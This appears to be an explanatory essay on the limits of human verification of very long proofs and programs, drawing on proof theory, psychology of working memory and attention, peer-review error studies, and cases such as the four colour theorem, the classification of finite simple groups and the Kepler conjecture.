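# Human verification of very long proofs, complex code and AI systems

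## What it takes to check a proof or a program

Undergraduates usually learn that a mathematical proof is a series of statements, each of which follows logically from earlier ones and from a fixed list of axioms, the assumptions a theory starts from. This definition puts no limit on the number of steps. For most of the history of mathematics that hardly mattered, because mathematicians assumed that one person could and should check a proof unaided. Prospect's *The future of proof* (2007) describes this assumption as unspoken. Computers, and more recently AI systems, now produce proofs and programs in which a person could check any single step, but nobody has time to check them all.

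Published proofs don't look much like the definition, because mathematicians leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in. Prospect compares this to giving directions to a distant village without explaining how to get the car out of the garage. The omissions make proofs readable, but they also hide most of the mistakes. Many attempted proofs fail at a step that looked too obvious to write out. The logician Gottlob Frege complained in 1893 that it is easy to make a proof look short by skipping steps (quoted in Buss, *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, 2021).

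A formal proof skips none. It is a proof in a fixed logical language in which every step follows from a listed rule, so that a program can check it. Take two assumptions: some property D holds of the number 1, and whenever D holds of a number x it also holds of the next number, s(x). Here is a formal proof that D holds of 3, which in this notation is ss1:

1. D(1). First assumption.
2. D(1) → D(s1). Second assumption, with 1 for x.
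3. D(s1). From lines 1 and 2.
4. D(s1) → D(ss1). Second assumption, with s1 for x.
5. D(ss1). From lines 3 and 4.

Lines 3 and 5 use modus ponens, the rule that infers "B" from "A" and "if A then B". To check line 5, a program looks up lines 3 and 4 and compares strings of symbols, which doesn't depend on what D means. Every line requires a similar comparison, so the time to check the whole proof grows roughly in proportion to its length. Logicians include a looser limit on checking time in the definition of a proof system. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, requires that a computer can tell in polynomial time (time bounded by some fixed power of the length) whether a given string is a proof of a given formula. In practice, people write formal proofs in software called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, where a small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each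 step.

Formalizing a proof makes it longer. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of the formal proof's length to that of the human original. A September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) offers the guess that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science, and that this is why so few of the field's theorems have been formalized in Lean.

### Finding a proof and checking one

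Checking a proof avoids the search needed to find one. The crudest search, which tries every string of symbols, quickly becomes infeasible. A computer can check any one string of 100 symbols in a tiny fraction of a second, but with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10<sup>170</sup> such strings.

Mathematicians search far better than that. Whether a general method can always do so is an open problem, which Kurt Gödel raised in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Gödel imagined a machine that takes a formula and a number n and decides whether the formula has a proof of n symbols, and he asked how fast its running time must grow with n. If it grew only like n or n², he wrote, a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from setting up the axioms, because one could pick n so large that a failure to find a proof made further thought pointless. Gödel considered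 such slow growth entirely possible. Buss points out that it would imply P = NP, which means that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Buss doubts it, arguing that mathematics has proved hard for people and machines even when they work together, and that some of this difficulty takes exactly the form of Gödel's question. AI's recent successes at finding proofs do not refute this argument from experience, since a system can be very good at the theorems people care about without being quick on all theorems.

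The result of a check doesn't depend on where the proof came from, so a careful checker can accept a proof from a source it has no reason to trust.

### What checking a program means

A program is also written in a formal language, but it doesn't contain a claim to check. Someone has to supply the claim as a specification, a precise description of what the program is supposed to do. People then check the program in some mixture of three ways.

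People can check a program by reading it or by testing it. In code review, someone other than the author reads the program, or a change to it, looking for faults. In testing, people run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expected. Tests catch many faults and, unlike reading, exercise the real program on a real machine. But they cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and running them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Faults that appear on rare inputs can therefore survive a lot of testing. For example, the Pentium chip that Intel was selling in 1994 nearly always divided correctly but gave wrong answers for certain numbers.

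The remaining way is formal verification, which means giving a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification. Consider a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. A tester can compare its output with n(n+1)/2 for the first thousand or even billion values of n, but a proof by induction covers every n in a few lines. If the machine's numbers have a maximum size, the loop gives wrong results for large n. A tester might never run into this problem, but the proof can't succeed until the specification includes the limit. Lean began as a tool for this kind of work and only later spread to mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A long program tends to need a long formal proof, though.

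### Checkable in principle, checked in practice

Philosophers and mathematicians call a proof surveyable if a person can read, follow and check it as a whole. They disagree about how much this matters. Every formal proof can be checked in principle, but many are not surveyable, and some are far from it.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a formal proof, 17 million lines long and written in Lean, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Five days later, colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, not counting comments and blank lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). A person who spent 10 seconds on each line and worked 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, would need about 24 years to read the first version and about five weeks to read the second.

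| | 17 million lines | 76,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds at 10 per line | 170 million | 760,000 |
| Hours | about 47,000 | about 211 |
| Working time | about 24 years | about 5 weeks |

Ten seconds a line is a generous assumption. At a minute a line, the same calculations give about 142 years and 32 weeks. The problem is also older than AI. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, came with a three-gigabyte computer file. Prospect equated the file with 10,000 novels and about 30 years of reading.

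These figures cover only reading through the text, but checking also takes memory. Pudlak compares checking a proof to following a lecture in which each lemma, or intermediate result, must stay on the blackboard until its last use. The size of the smallest sufficient blackboard measures how much the checker must hold in memory at once. A line of Lean is also not the same as a step of the proof. It is often an instruction that starts a calculation or a small search, so a person reading the source sees much less than the kernel checks.

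### Why nobody can bound the length in advance

Arithmetic has no rule for calculating, from the number of symbols in a provable statement, the maximum number of pages its shortest proof could take.

For any computable function b, meaning one that a program can calculate, some provable statement of length n has no proof of length b(n) or less, however fast b grows. Suppose instead that every provable statement had a proof within that limit. A program could then settle whether any given statement is provable by calculating b(n), listing every string of symbols up to that length, and checking whether each one is a proof. The list is finite and each check is mechanical, so the program would finish, and if it found no proof, none would exist. But work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 showed that no program can settle provability, either in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics,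 or in arithmetic. Specifications of programs can express statements of arithmetic, so there is no computable limit on the length of the shortest proofs that programs are correct either.

The argument depends on the theory. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is decidable, meaning a program can settle every question in it, and a computable bound does exist there. The argument also doesn't show that any particular theorem lacks a short proof. Logicians would like to show this for the four colour theorem, for instance, whose known proofs rely on long computer calculations. Pudlak called that a very distant goal, because the known lower bounds concern either artificial statements or very weak systems. A proof may be long only because nobody has yet found a short one, as the cut from 17 million lines to 76,000 illustrates.

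The length of a theorem's shortest proof also depends on what one may assume. First-order arithmetic covers only numbers, second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. In 1936 Gödel announced that, for any computable function g, each order has infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof is longer than g(k), where k is the length of the same theorem's shortest proof one order up. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) quotes Gödel as saying that moving up shortens such proofs "by an extraordinary amount". Gödel measured length in steps and never published a proof. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved the version that counts symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of the version that counts steps, in the ordinary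 language of plus and times.

The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski argument, which Pudlak sets out in a few lines, is another version of the search argument. Let T be a theory and A a new axiom, such that T plus "not A" is undecidable. Suppose there were a computable limit on how much adding A could shorten proofs. For any sentence φ, "A or φ" has a trivial proof once A is an axiom. So if T alone proves "A or φ", some proof in T is no longer than a length that a program can calculate, and the program can find out whether T proves it by searching every proof up to that length. But T proves "A or φ" exactly when T plus "not A" proves φ. The search would therefore decide T plus "not A", which is undecidable, so there is no such limit.

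In every theory that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, adding any axiom that the theory does not already prove will shorten some proofs beyond any computable limit. But a reader of the short proof has to believe the new axiom. Sometimes this takes little extra trust. For example, Gödel–Bernays set theory proves exactly the same statements about sets as the usual Zermelo–Fraenkel theory, but some of those statements have vastly shorter proofs in Gödel–Bernays.

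### Boolos's curious inference

Gödel's theorem guarantees that such cases exist without displaying a memorable one. The philosopher George Boolos supplied one in 1987, in a paper called "A Curious Inference". It has five premises, and the last two are the assumptions about D from the small proof above:

1. f(n, 1) = s1
2. f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x)
3. f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x))
4. D(1)
5. If D(x), then D(sx)

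The conclusion is D(f(ssss1, ssss1)). If 1 is the number one and s means "the next number", the claim is that D holds of f(5, 5).

We can calculate f from premises 1 to 3. They give f(1, x) = 2x and f(2, x) = 2<sup>x</sup>. The value of f(3, x) is a tower of powers containing x twos, so f(3, 4) is 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 to the power 2, or 65,536. Then f(4, 3) = f(3, 4) = 65,536, and f(4, 4) = f(3, 65,536), which is a tower of 65,536 twos. The number f(5, 5) is far larger than that.

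The conclusion is obviously true, since D holds of 1 and passes from each number to the next. The direct way to prove it is to continue the five-line proof through D(1), D(s1), D(ss1) and so on up to f(5, 5). That takes one use of modus ponens for every number, plus a proof that f(5, 5) equals the final numeral, so the whole proof is too long for anyone to write down. Boolos showed that no much better proof is available in first-order logic. Ketland (2025) recounts in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* that any derivation in the standard textbook system Boolos analysed has at least f(4, 4) symbols. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that lemmas do not solve the problem in first-order logic because the lemma needed is about properties in general, and first-order logic has variables only for individual objects.

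Second-order logic has variables for sets of objects too, and there the proof fits on about a page. It runs as follows.

- Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, along with any x, also contains sx. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set.
- N is itself inductive, and it lies inside every other inductive set. By premises 4 and 5 the things with property D form an inductive set. So everything in N has D.
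- For every x in N, f(1, x) is in N. This holds at x = 1, because f(1, 1) = s1. If it holds for x, it holds for sx, because f(1, sx) is just two steps beyond f(1, x).
- Now suppose that, for some n, f(n, x) is in N whenever x is. Then the same is true of sn. At x = 1 the value is s1, which is in N. And if f(sn, x) is in N, then f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)) is in N by the supposition.
- So f(n, x) is in N for all n and x in N. The number ssss1 is in N, hence f(ssss1, ssss1) is too, and hence it has D.

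The proof never calculates f(5, 5). It is shorter entirely because of the definition of N. First-order logic cannot state this definition, but second-order logic can, because under its comprehension principle any condition one can write down defines a set. Axioms of set theory would also permit the definition, so the example is no obstacle to working mathematicians or to present-day proof assistants. Ketland split the argument into fourteen lemmas, and Isabelle quickly verified each of them.

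More ordinary inferences can also require very long first-order derivations. If 100 people live in 99 houses, and each person lives in one house, then at least two people share a house. This is obvious, and a proof using numbers and functions takes a few lines. Ketland estimated that a first-order derivation that doesn't refer to numbers or sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols. Boolos concluded that people cannot be recognising such inferences by anything like a first-order derivation.

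Computers, too, need the right definition before they can find the short proof. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave Boolos's problem to several automated provers for higher-order logic, which extends second-order logic. None of them could solve it without help. Once the researchers supplied two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for membership of f(x, y) in the smallest inductive set, several provers found the lemmas and finished the proof on their own. When the researchers combined the two definitions into one, the prover E needed only a few milliseconds.

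## How much one reader can check

Someone can read every line of a proof and still miss a mistake. Psychologists have measured several of the reasons, and researchers have also watched mathematicians and journal reviewers at work to see which mistakes they catch.

### What a reader can hold in mind

To check a step, a reader has to bring together the new line, the earlier lines it depends on and the rule that connects them. This takes working memory, the small store that holds information while a person is using it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its size at about seven items, which he called chunks. The limit depends much more on the number of chunks than on how much information each one carries. In one experiment that Miller described, people could repeat back about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or about five short English words from a list of a thousand, although the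 five words carry more than five times as much information.

Miller's figure of seven now looks too high. Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that Miller had meant it as a rough figure, and that the real limit is three to five chunks. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* summarizes later experiments in which people recalled only about three chunks when the task stopped them from silently repeating the list.

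A reader can hold only a few facts in mind at once, but can still follow a much longer proof on paper by looking back at earlier lines. The limit applies to the facts needed for a single step. A step that uses two lemmas, a definition and three earlier assumptions exceeds it, unless the reader can combine some of them.

People can learn to combine items into larger units. Miller's example was a trainee telegraph operator, who at first hears every dot and dash separately, then hears letters, and later whole words. The researcher Sidney Smith practiced renaming groups of binary digits, for instance calling 101 "5", until he could repeat about 40 digits after one hearing. He also taught such schemes to 20 other people, who studied them for five or ten minutes and improved, but by less than expected. Miller thought the renaming has to be almost automatic, because otherwise a person loses the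 next group while still translating the last.

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good club player about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others. The master's advantage came from recognizing familiar groups of pieces, which were rare on the random boards.

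Experts presumably read proofs in a similar way, recognizing half a page as one standard argument. This makes long proofs readable, but the ability may not carry over to a proof from another field, or to one that a machine found by an unfamiliar route. Grouping can also hide mistakes. Miller noted that eyewitnesses tend to remember their own description of an event, and that their errors follow from that description. Likewise, a reader who groups ten lines as "the usual induction" may remember the usual induction even if one line departs from it.

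### Attention, and trust in a machine's verdict

Attention also falls during long tasks. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report the rare jumps of two steps instead of one. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour. Reading a proof is less monotonous, and readers can take breaks, so Mackworth's figures don't carry over directly. But a reader of the 76,000-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to stay alert for weeks.

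People may also check less carefully when they already have a machine's result. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on this in 2010, much of it on pilots and operators of automated equipment. They found that people miss problems the machine fails to flag, and sometimes follow its advice when it is wrong. These errors were especially likely when people were doing other tasks at the same time. Both experts and beginners made them, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented them.

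Relying on a machine does no harm if its verdict is correct, as with the kernel of a proof assistant. It is a problem with tools that are only usually right, such as an AI system that reviews proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. People who read a proof after such a tool tend to look least carefully at the parts it approved, which are where any mistakes it missed will be.

Readers place similar trust in human authors. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged the same arguments differently depending on whether researchers attributed them to a fellow mathematician or an undergraduate.

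### Mathematicians reading short proofs

Much of the evidence on how experts check proofs concerns proofs of ten lines or fewer. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six short arguments. The first four were purported proofs that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n.

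| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Muddled algebra | 0 | 9 |
| 2. Contradiction, in two cases | 7 | 11 |
| 3. Correct, but with the key step unexplained | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Assumes what it should prove | 0 | 11 |
| 5. Integral of 1/x, found by a limit | 6 | 11 |
| 6. Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, using a false claim | 0 | 8 |

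The mathematicians rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes (1, 4 and 6) in all 36 judgments, while the undergraduates accepted them in 28 of 54. The mistake in argument 6 is easy to miss. It is the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. But 9 leaves remainder 1, and its only prime factor is 3.

A reader who rejects a flawed argument may not have found its mistake. Weber (2008) recounts a study in which 13 mathematics undergraduates judged a flawed proof about real numbers. Six rejected it, but only two gave a sound mathematical reason.

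The eye movements suggest what the mathematicians did differently. They took about as long as the students overall, but spent less of that time on formulas (45%, compared with 55%) and more on the words that express the logic. Their eyes moved between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines, back and forth. In argument 6 this happened mainly where one line was supposed to follow from another, so the mathematicians were probably working out the missing reasons.

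The mathematicians spent roughly 13 minutes viewing the six arguments, or nearly 20 seconds a line. At that pace, the 76,000-line Riemann proof would take about ten weeks of full-time reading, even if its lines were as easy as these.

Some mathematicians say that they skim a proof for its structure before reading the details. Eye-movement recordings do not support this, since on average the mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time. The proofs were short, which might explain the lack of skimming, but *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) found no skimming of research papers either.

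### Why they disagreed

Arguments 2, 3 and 5 split the twelve mathematicians almost evenly. Twelve is too few to settle whether the split came from carelessness or different standards, so Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues showed argument 5 to 109 research mathematicians and told them that its author had submitted it to a journal (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013).

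The argument begins with the rule that, for any power k except −1, the integral of x<sup>k</sup> is (x<sup>k+1</sup> − 1)/(k + 1) plus a constant. As k approaches −1, this expression approaches the natural logarithm of x. The argument's conclusion is that the integral of x<sup>−1</sup> is the logarithm plus a constant. This is correct, but it requires swapping the order of integrating and taking a limit, which can give a wrong answer in general. The swap works here, but the argument includes no explanation of why.

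Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos report in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that 29 of the mathematicians (27%) called the argument valid and 80 called it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians. The researchers then pointed out the unexplained swap and asked whether it was enough to make the argument invalid. Most participants considered the objection reasonable, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument said it was not enough. This suggests that most of the 29 had not simply overlooked the gap.

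Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. Giaquinto (2016), in *Mathematical proof*, replied that the data do not rule out an objective standard. The experiment is compatible with this reply, because it used one argument with one gap that can be filled. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians mostly agreed on ordinary proofs, but disagreed about an argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer. Together, the studies suggest that mathematicians agree fairly well about which steps are false, but less well about how much an author may leave out.

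Readers also often fill a gap without proving the missing step. Weber and colleagues describe a study in which eight mathematicians checked several proofs and were unsure about a step on 77 occasions. They proved the step on only 15 of those occasions. More often they sketched an informal argument (33 times) or tried examples (19 times), sometimes just one. In a survey of 54 mathematicians who had refereed papers, 43% agreed that they often check a doubtful statement with a few well-chosen examples and then read on, and 28% disagreed. Checking examples is a sensible use of limited time, but a false statement can hold in every example a reader tries.

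### Errors planted for reviewers to find

Medical journals have measured how many mistakes reviewers miss by planting a known number in a paper. In 1998 Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who reported back commented on an average of two. According to *The Peer Review Process*, none found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a measurable difference.

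Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, report a trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training before the later papers, in person or from a self-taught package, but it had little effect. A Cochrane review of ten studies of reviewer training likewise found that training may improve error detection slightly.

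Mathematicians probably catch a larger share of the false steps in a proof than the 25% to 33% of planted errors that these reviewers caught. The planted errors were in the design and reporting of studies, and spotting them often means noticing that something is missing. The trials also counted only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list others. But this can't fully explain the low rates, because the reviewers in Schroter's trial who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did.

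### How missed errors add up

Even a very good reader misses something occasionally, and in a long proof there are many opportunities. Suppose that a proof has n steps, that each step has a probability p of containing a fault, and that a reader notices any given fault with probability q. A fault survives at a particular step only if the author made one and the reader missed it, which has probability p(1 − q). If the steps are independent, the probability that no fault survives anywhere is

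(1 − p(1 − q))<sup>n</sup>.

If a proof has 10,000 steps, with an average of one fault per thousand steps, and a reader notices 90% of faults, then the proof starts with ten faults on average and the reader misses one of them. The probability that no fault remains after the reading is 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 37%. Without a reader, it would be about 1 in 22,000. For a proof of 100 steps, the probability with the same reader would be 99%.

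Inglis and Alcock's study offers some evidence on whether 90% is realistic. The mathematicians in it rejected every clearly flawed argument, but 36 correct judgments in a row are still compatible with missing up to about 8%, even if we treat the judgments as independent. That miss rate would hardly matter for a ten-line proof, but it would matter a great deal over 10,000 steps, where fatigue and unfamiliar material would probably make it worse.

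Finding no faults is also weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. If p and q are fixed, the number of faults a reader finds gives almost no information about how many remain, and a reader who finds none of the expected ten should still expect to have missed about one. In practice nobody knows p in advance, so a clean reading is encouraging mainly because it suggests that the author was careful.

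More readers help a lot if they miss different faults. With three independent readers, all three miss a given fault only one time in a thousand, and the probability that no fault survives rises from 37% to about 99%. If each reader found only 29% of faults, as the reviewers did with Schroter's first paper, reaching 99% would take 21 readers.

But readers are rarely independent. They have often learned from the same textbooks, they skip the same "obvious" steps, and they may all trust the same author or software. Schroter's trial gives some evidence of this. Reviewers found about a third of the major errors overall, but over 60% of those who rejected a paper had spotted its biased randomization, a fault in how patients were assigned to treatments. Since some errors were much easier to find than others, reviewers must often have missed the same ones.

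Suppose that a certain share of faults is invisible to every reader, and that each reader still finds 90% of all faults on average. The table shows the probability that no fault survives in the 10,000-step proof.

| Readers | No shared blind spots | 1% of faults invisible to all | 5% of faults invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 90% | 83% | 59% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% | 61% |
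| 10 | over 99.9% | 90% | 61% |

If 5% of faults are invisible to all readers of one kind, adding more of those readers never raises the figure above 61%. One reader with a different background could help more than seven more of the same kind. For this reason, the pure and applied mathematicians who disagreed about the integral of 1/x would make a better pair of checkers than two who agreed about everything.

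The formula includes many faults that are harmless because the theorem is true and someone can repair the proof. Weber and colleagues cite a 1972 estimate that half of all published proofs contain errors. If that is right, and a typical published proof has 1,000 steps (a guess), about seven faults per 10,000 steps reach print. Mathematicians can tolerate this partly because they reuse important results, which gives them many chances to find a serious error. They are less likely to find one in a long proof that few people build on.

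### Descartes and Hume on long reasoning

In the *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished work from the 1620s, René Descartes thought that people can be certain of what they see clearly all at once, but that a long deduction also depends on memory. Someone may know how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, and still not see how A relates to E without recalling all four relations. His remedy was to go through the chain repeatedly, faster each time, until he hardly relied on memory and seemed to see the whole chain at once. He also warned that leaving out even a small link destroys the certainty of the conclusion.

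In modern terms, Descartes recommended that readers turn the chain into a single chunk. This is good advice for four relations, but nobody can do it for 10,000 steps. Repetition by one person is also a weak check, because a reader who accepted a false step once will often accept it again. Going through the chain faster may even make the false step harder to notice.

David Hume made a more radical argument in the section on scepticism about reason in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). The rules of arithmetic are certain, he wrote, but people apply them fallibly, so any result they reach is only probable. He gave the example of a mathematician with a new result, whose confidence increases "every time he runs over his proof" and increases further with the approval of friends and then of the learned world.

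Hume then considered a long addition. Nobody would claim to be completely certain of the total. One can shorten the addition one number at a time until only two numbers are left, and probability never turns into certainty along the way. If every single addition were certain, the long one would be too, so Hume concluded that even the simplest sum is only probable. The formula is consistent with this, since if each step has any chance of error, a single step is slightly uncertain and a long enough chain is almost sure to fail.

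Suppose I think a total is 90% likely to be right. Hume said I should lower that figure because I could have misjudged my own reliability. My judgment about that correction is also fallible, so I should lower the figure again, and so on until no confidence remains. Hume didn't think anyone actually reasons like this. People go on believing because the mind cannot follow such a series of doubts very far.

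The main reply is that doubting an estimate makes it less precise but is no reason to lower it. If a 90% estimate could be wrong, the true figure might be 85%, but it might equally be 95%, and the average is still 90%. Even an endless series of reductions would not have to end at zero. Cutting full confidence by 10%, then by 1%, then by 0.1% and so on forever leaves about 89%.

The reply removes the endless regress, but a long addition is still less certain than a short one. Hume observed that merchants structured their accounts to make the result more reliable than the accountant's skill alone could. Double-entry bookkeeping, for example, records every amount twice, so a slip in one entry usually leaves the two totals unequal.

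## How mathematicians check proofs too long for one person

When a proof is too long for one person to check, mathematicians divide the pages among several people. Journals also send the proof to referees, experts who judge it before publication. Afterwards, other mathematicians use the result, and some look for simpler proofs. Most people who rely on a long proof never read it and trust those who did.

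### What shared checking catches

Dividing the work among referees worked well for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Wiles submitted about 200 pages in 1993, and the journal's editor gave each of six referees one part. Nicholas Katz spent that summer on his part and sent Wiles a question whenever he couldn't follow a line. Wiles could answer every question except one, which exposed a serious gap. Bailey's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) recounts that Wiles repaired the proof with his former student Richard Taylor and published it in 1995. An AI system has since produced a formal proof, so the theorem is not in doubt.

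Katz had few enough pages that he could question every one. But readers who each take one part can miss mistakes in how the parts fit together. If chapter 5 uses a lemma from chapter 2 in a slightly more general form than chapter 2 proves, each chapter's reader can find that chapter correct even though the whole proof is wrong.

Most papers get only one or two referees, who are unpaid and busy. They are good at noticing claims that conflict with something they know, but worse at noticing a false step that looks routine.

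People who later use a theorem test its statement much more than its proof. If the theorem is false, someone may eventually derive a consequence from it that they know to be wrong, but an error in the proof of a true theorem can remain indefinitely. A second proof by a different route is a better test because it is unlikely to contain the same mistake, but people look for one only when the theorem matters to them.

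Mathematicians rely on trust to build on thousands of pages they have no time to read, but that trust sometimes depends on very few readers. The algebraist Efim Zelmanov, a contributor to *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022), knows of far-reaching results that have been around for quite a while but that only their authors can claim to understand in detail.

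### The four colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 and Peter Guthrie Tait published another in 1880, but each contained a mistake that went unnoticed for eleven years. Percy Heawood found the mistake in Kempe's proof and used the sound part of the argument to prove that five colours are enough.

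Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, building on Kempe's approach. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Appel and Haken made a list of configurations, which are small arrangements of countries, and showed two things:

- Any such smallest map must contain at least one configuration on the list.
- Every configuration on the list is reducible. This means that a map containing it can be swapped for a smaller one, and any four-colouring of the smaller map leads to a four-colouring of the original.

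The smaller map has a four-colouring, because the original was the smallest map without one. So the original has one too, which is a contradiction.

Published accounts differ on how many configurations were on the list. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* gives 1,834, while others give 1,936. The figures seem to come from two versions of the proof. The list had 1,936 configurations when Appel and Haken announced their result, and they had cut it to 1,834 by the time they published the details in 1977.

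A computer took over a thousand hours to check that the configurations were reducible, and other people later repeated this check with their own programs. The argument that the list was complete depended largely on people. It filled more than 400 pages of microfiche, which Haken's daughter Dorothea helped to check. Many mathematicians distrusted the computer, but the best-known error was in the part people had checked by hand. Ulrich Schmidt found it in 1981 after working through about 40% of that part for a thesis. Appel and Haken corrected it in a 1989 book, along with several errors others had found.

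As far as anyone knows, no single person has ever checked all of Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four color theorem. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried, soon gave up, and wrote their own proof, which needed only 633 configurations. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a formal proof in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. Mathematicians stopped doubting the theorem, but philosophers still argue about how Appel and Haken's proof affected the idea of proof.

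### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries that one can combine, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 groups, called sporadic, that belong to none of the families.

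About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups in some 500 articles, most of which appeared between 1955 and 1983. Estimates of the proof's length range from 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages. Hazewinkel (2004) wrote in *Mathematical knowledge management is needed* that describing the sporadic groups takes a few hundred pages, but proving that there are no others would take well over 5,000. Reading 15,000 pages at an hour a page, which is fast for this material, would take one person seven and a half working years.

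Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but one large case, the quasithin groups, still depended on an unfinished manuscript of about 800 pages that Geoffrey Mason never published. Some specialists knew this. Jean-Pierre Serre later complained that when he asked them about the gap, they told him it was not a gap, just something that nobody had written up. Other mathematicians went on citing the theorem. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes of about 1,200 pages. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a smaller one, a case that earlier authors had missed because of a miscalculation about one of the sporadic groups.

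Referees had reviewed every published article, but none was responsible for the whole proof, so a missing piece was easier to overlook than a wrong one. Two decades of use did not reveal the gap either, because the list was correct and nobody who relied on it ran into a contradiction.

Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon started a simpler and more unified proof. Its first volume appeared in 1994 and its tenth in 2023. They wanted to finish it while people who understood the original were still available. A proof that depends on a few dozen experts becomes harder to check as they retire.

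### The Kepler conjecture

In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture to the *Annals of Mathematics* as about 300 pages of text and a three-gigabyte computer file. The journal appointed twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, who held a seminar on the proof and worked on it for about four years. The claims they checked were correct, but they could not check every claim or the computer calculations. The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that they could not certify the whole proof. In 2003 they told the editors that they were 99% certain the proof was correct and had no energy left to continue. The 99% was their judgment, since there was no way to calculate it.

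The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and the full text appeared elsewhere in 2006. Hales was not satisfied with 99% certainty, and in 2003 he had started Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof, which he expected to take about 20 years of work. He and about twenty colleagues finished it in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle.

While preparing for this, the team reorganized the argument and published a list of errors in the original text, all of which could be repaired. The referees' confidence in the theorem was therefore justified, even though twelve experts had missed mistakes in the proof after four years of work.

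### The abc conjecture

Hales and his referees agreed on what remained to be checked. The dispute over the abc conjecture is harder to resolve because the two sides disagree about whether a crucial step has been proved.

The conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c, where a and b have no common factor. The number r is the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. Usually c is smaller than r, but not always. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is 30 and c is 32. The conjecture is that c is rarely much larger than r. More precisely, for any ε greater than 0, only finitely many examples have c greater than r<sup>1+ε</sup>.

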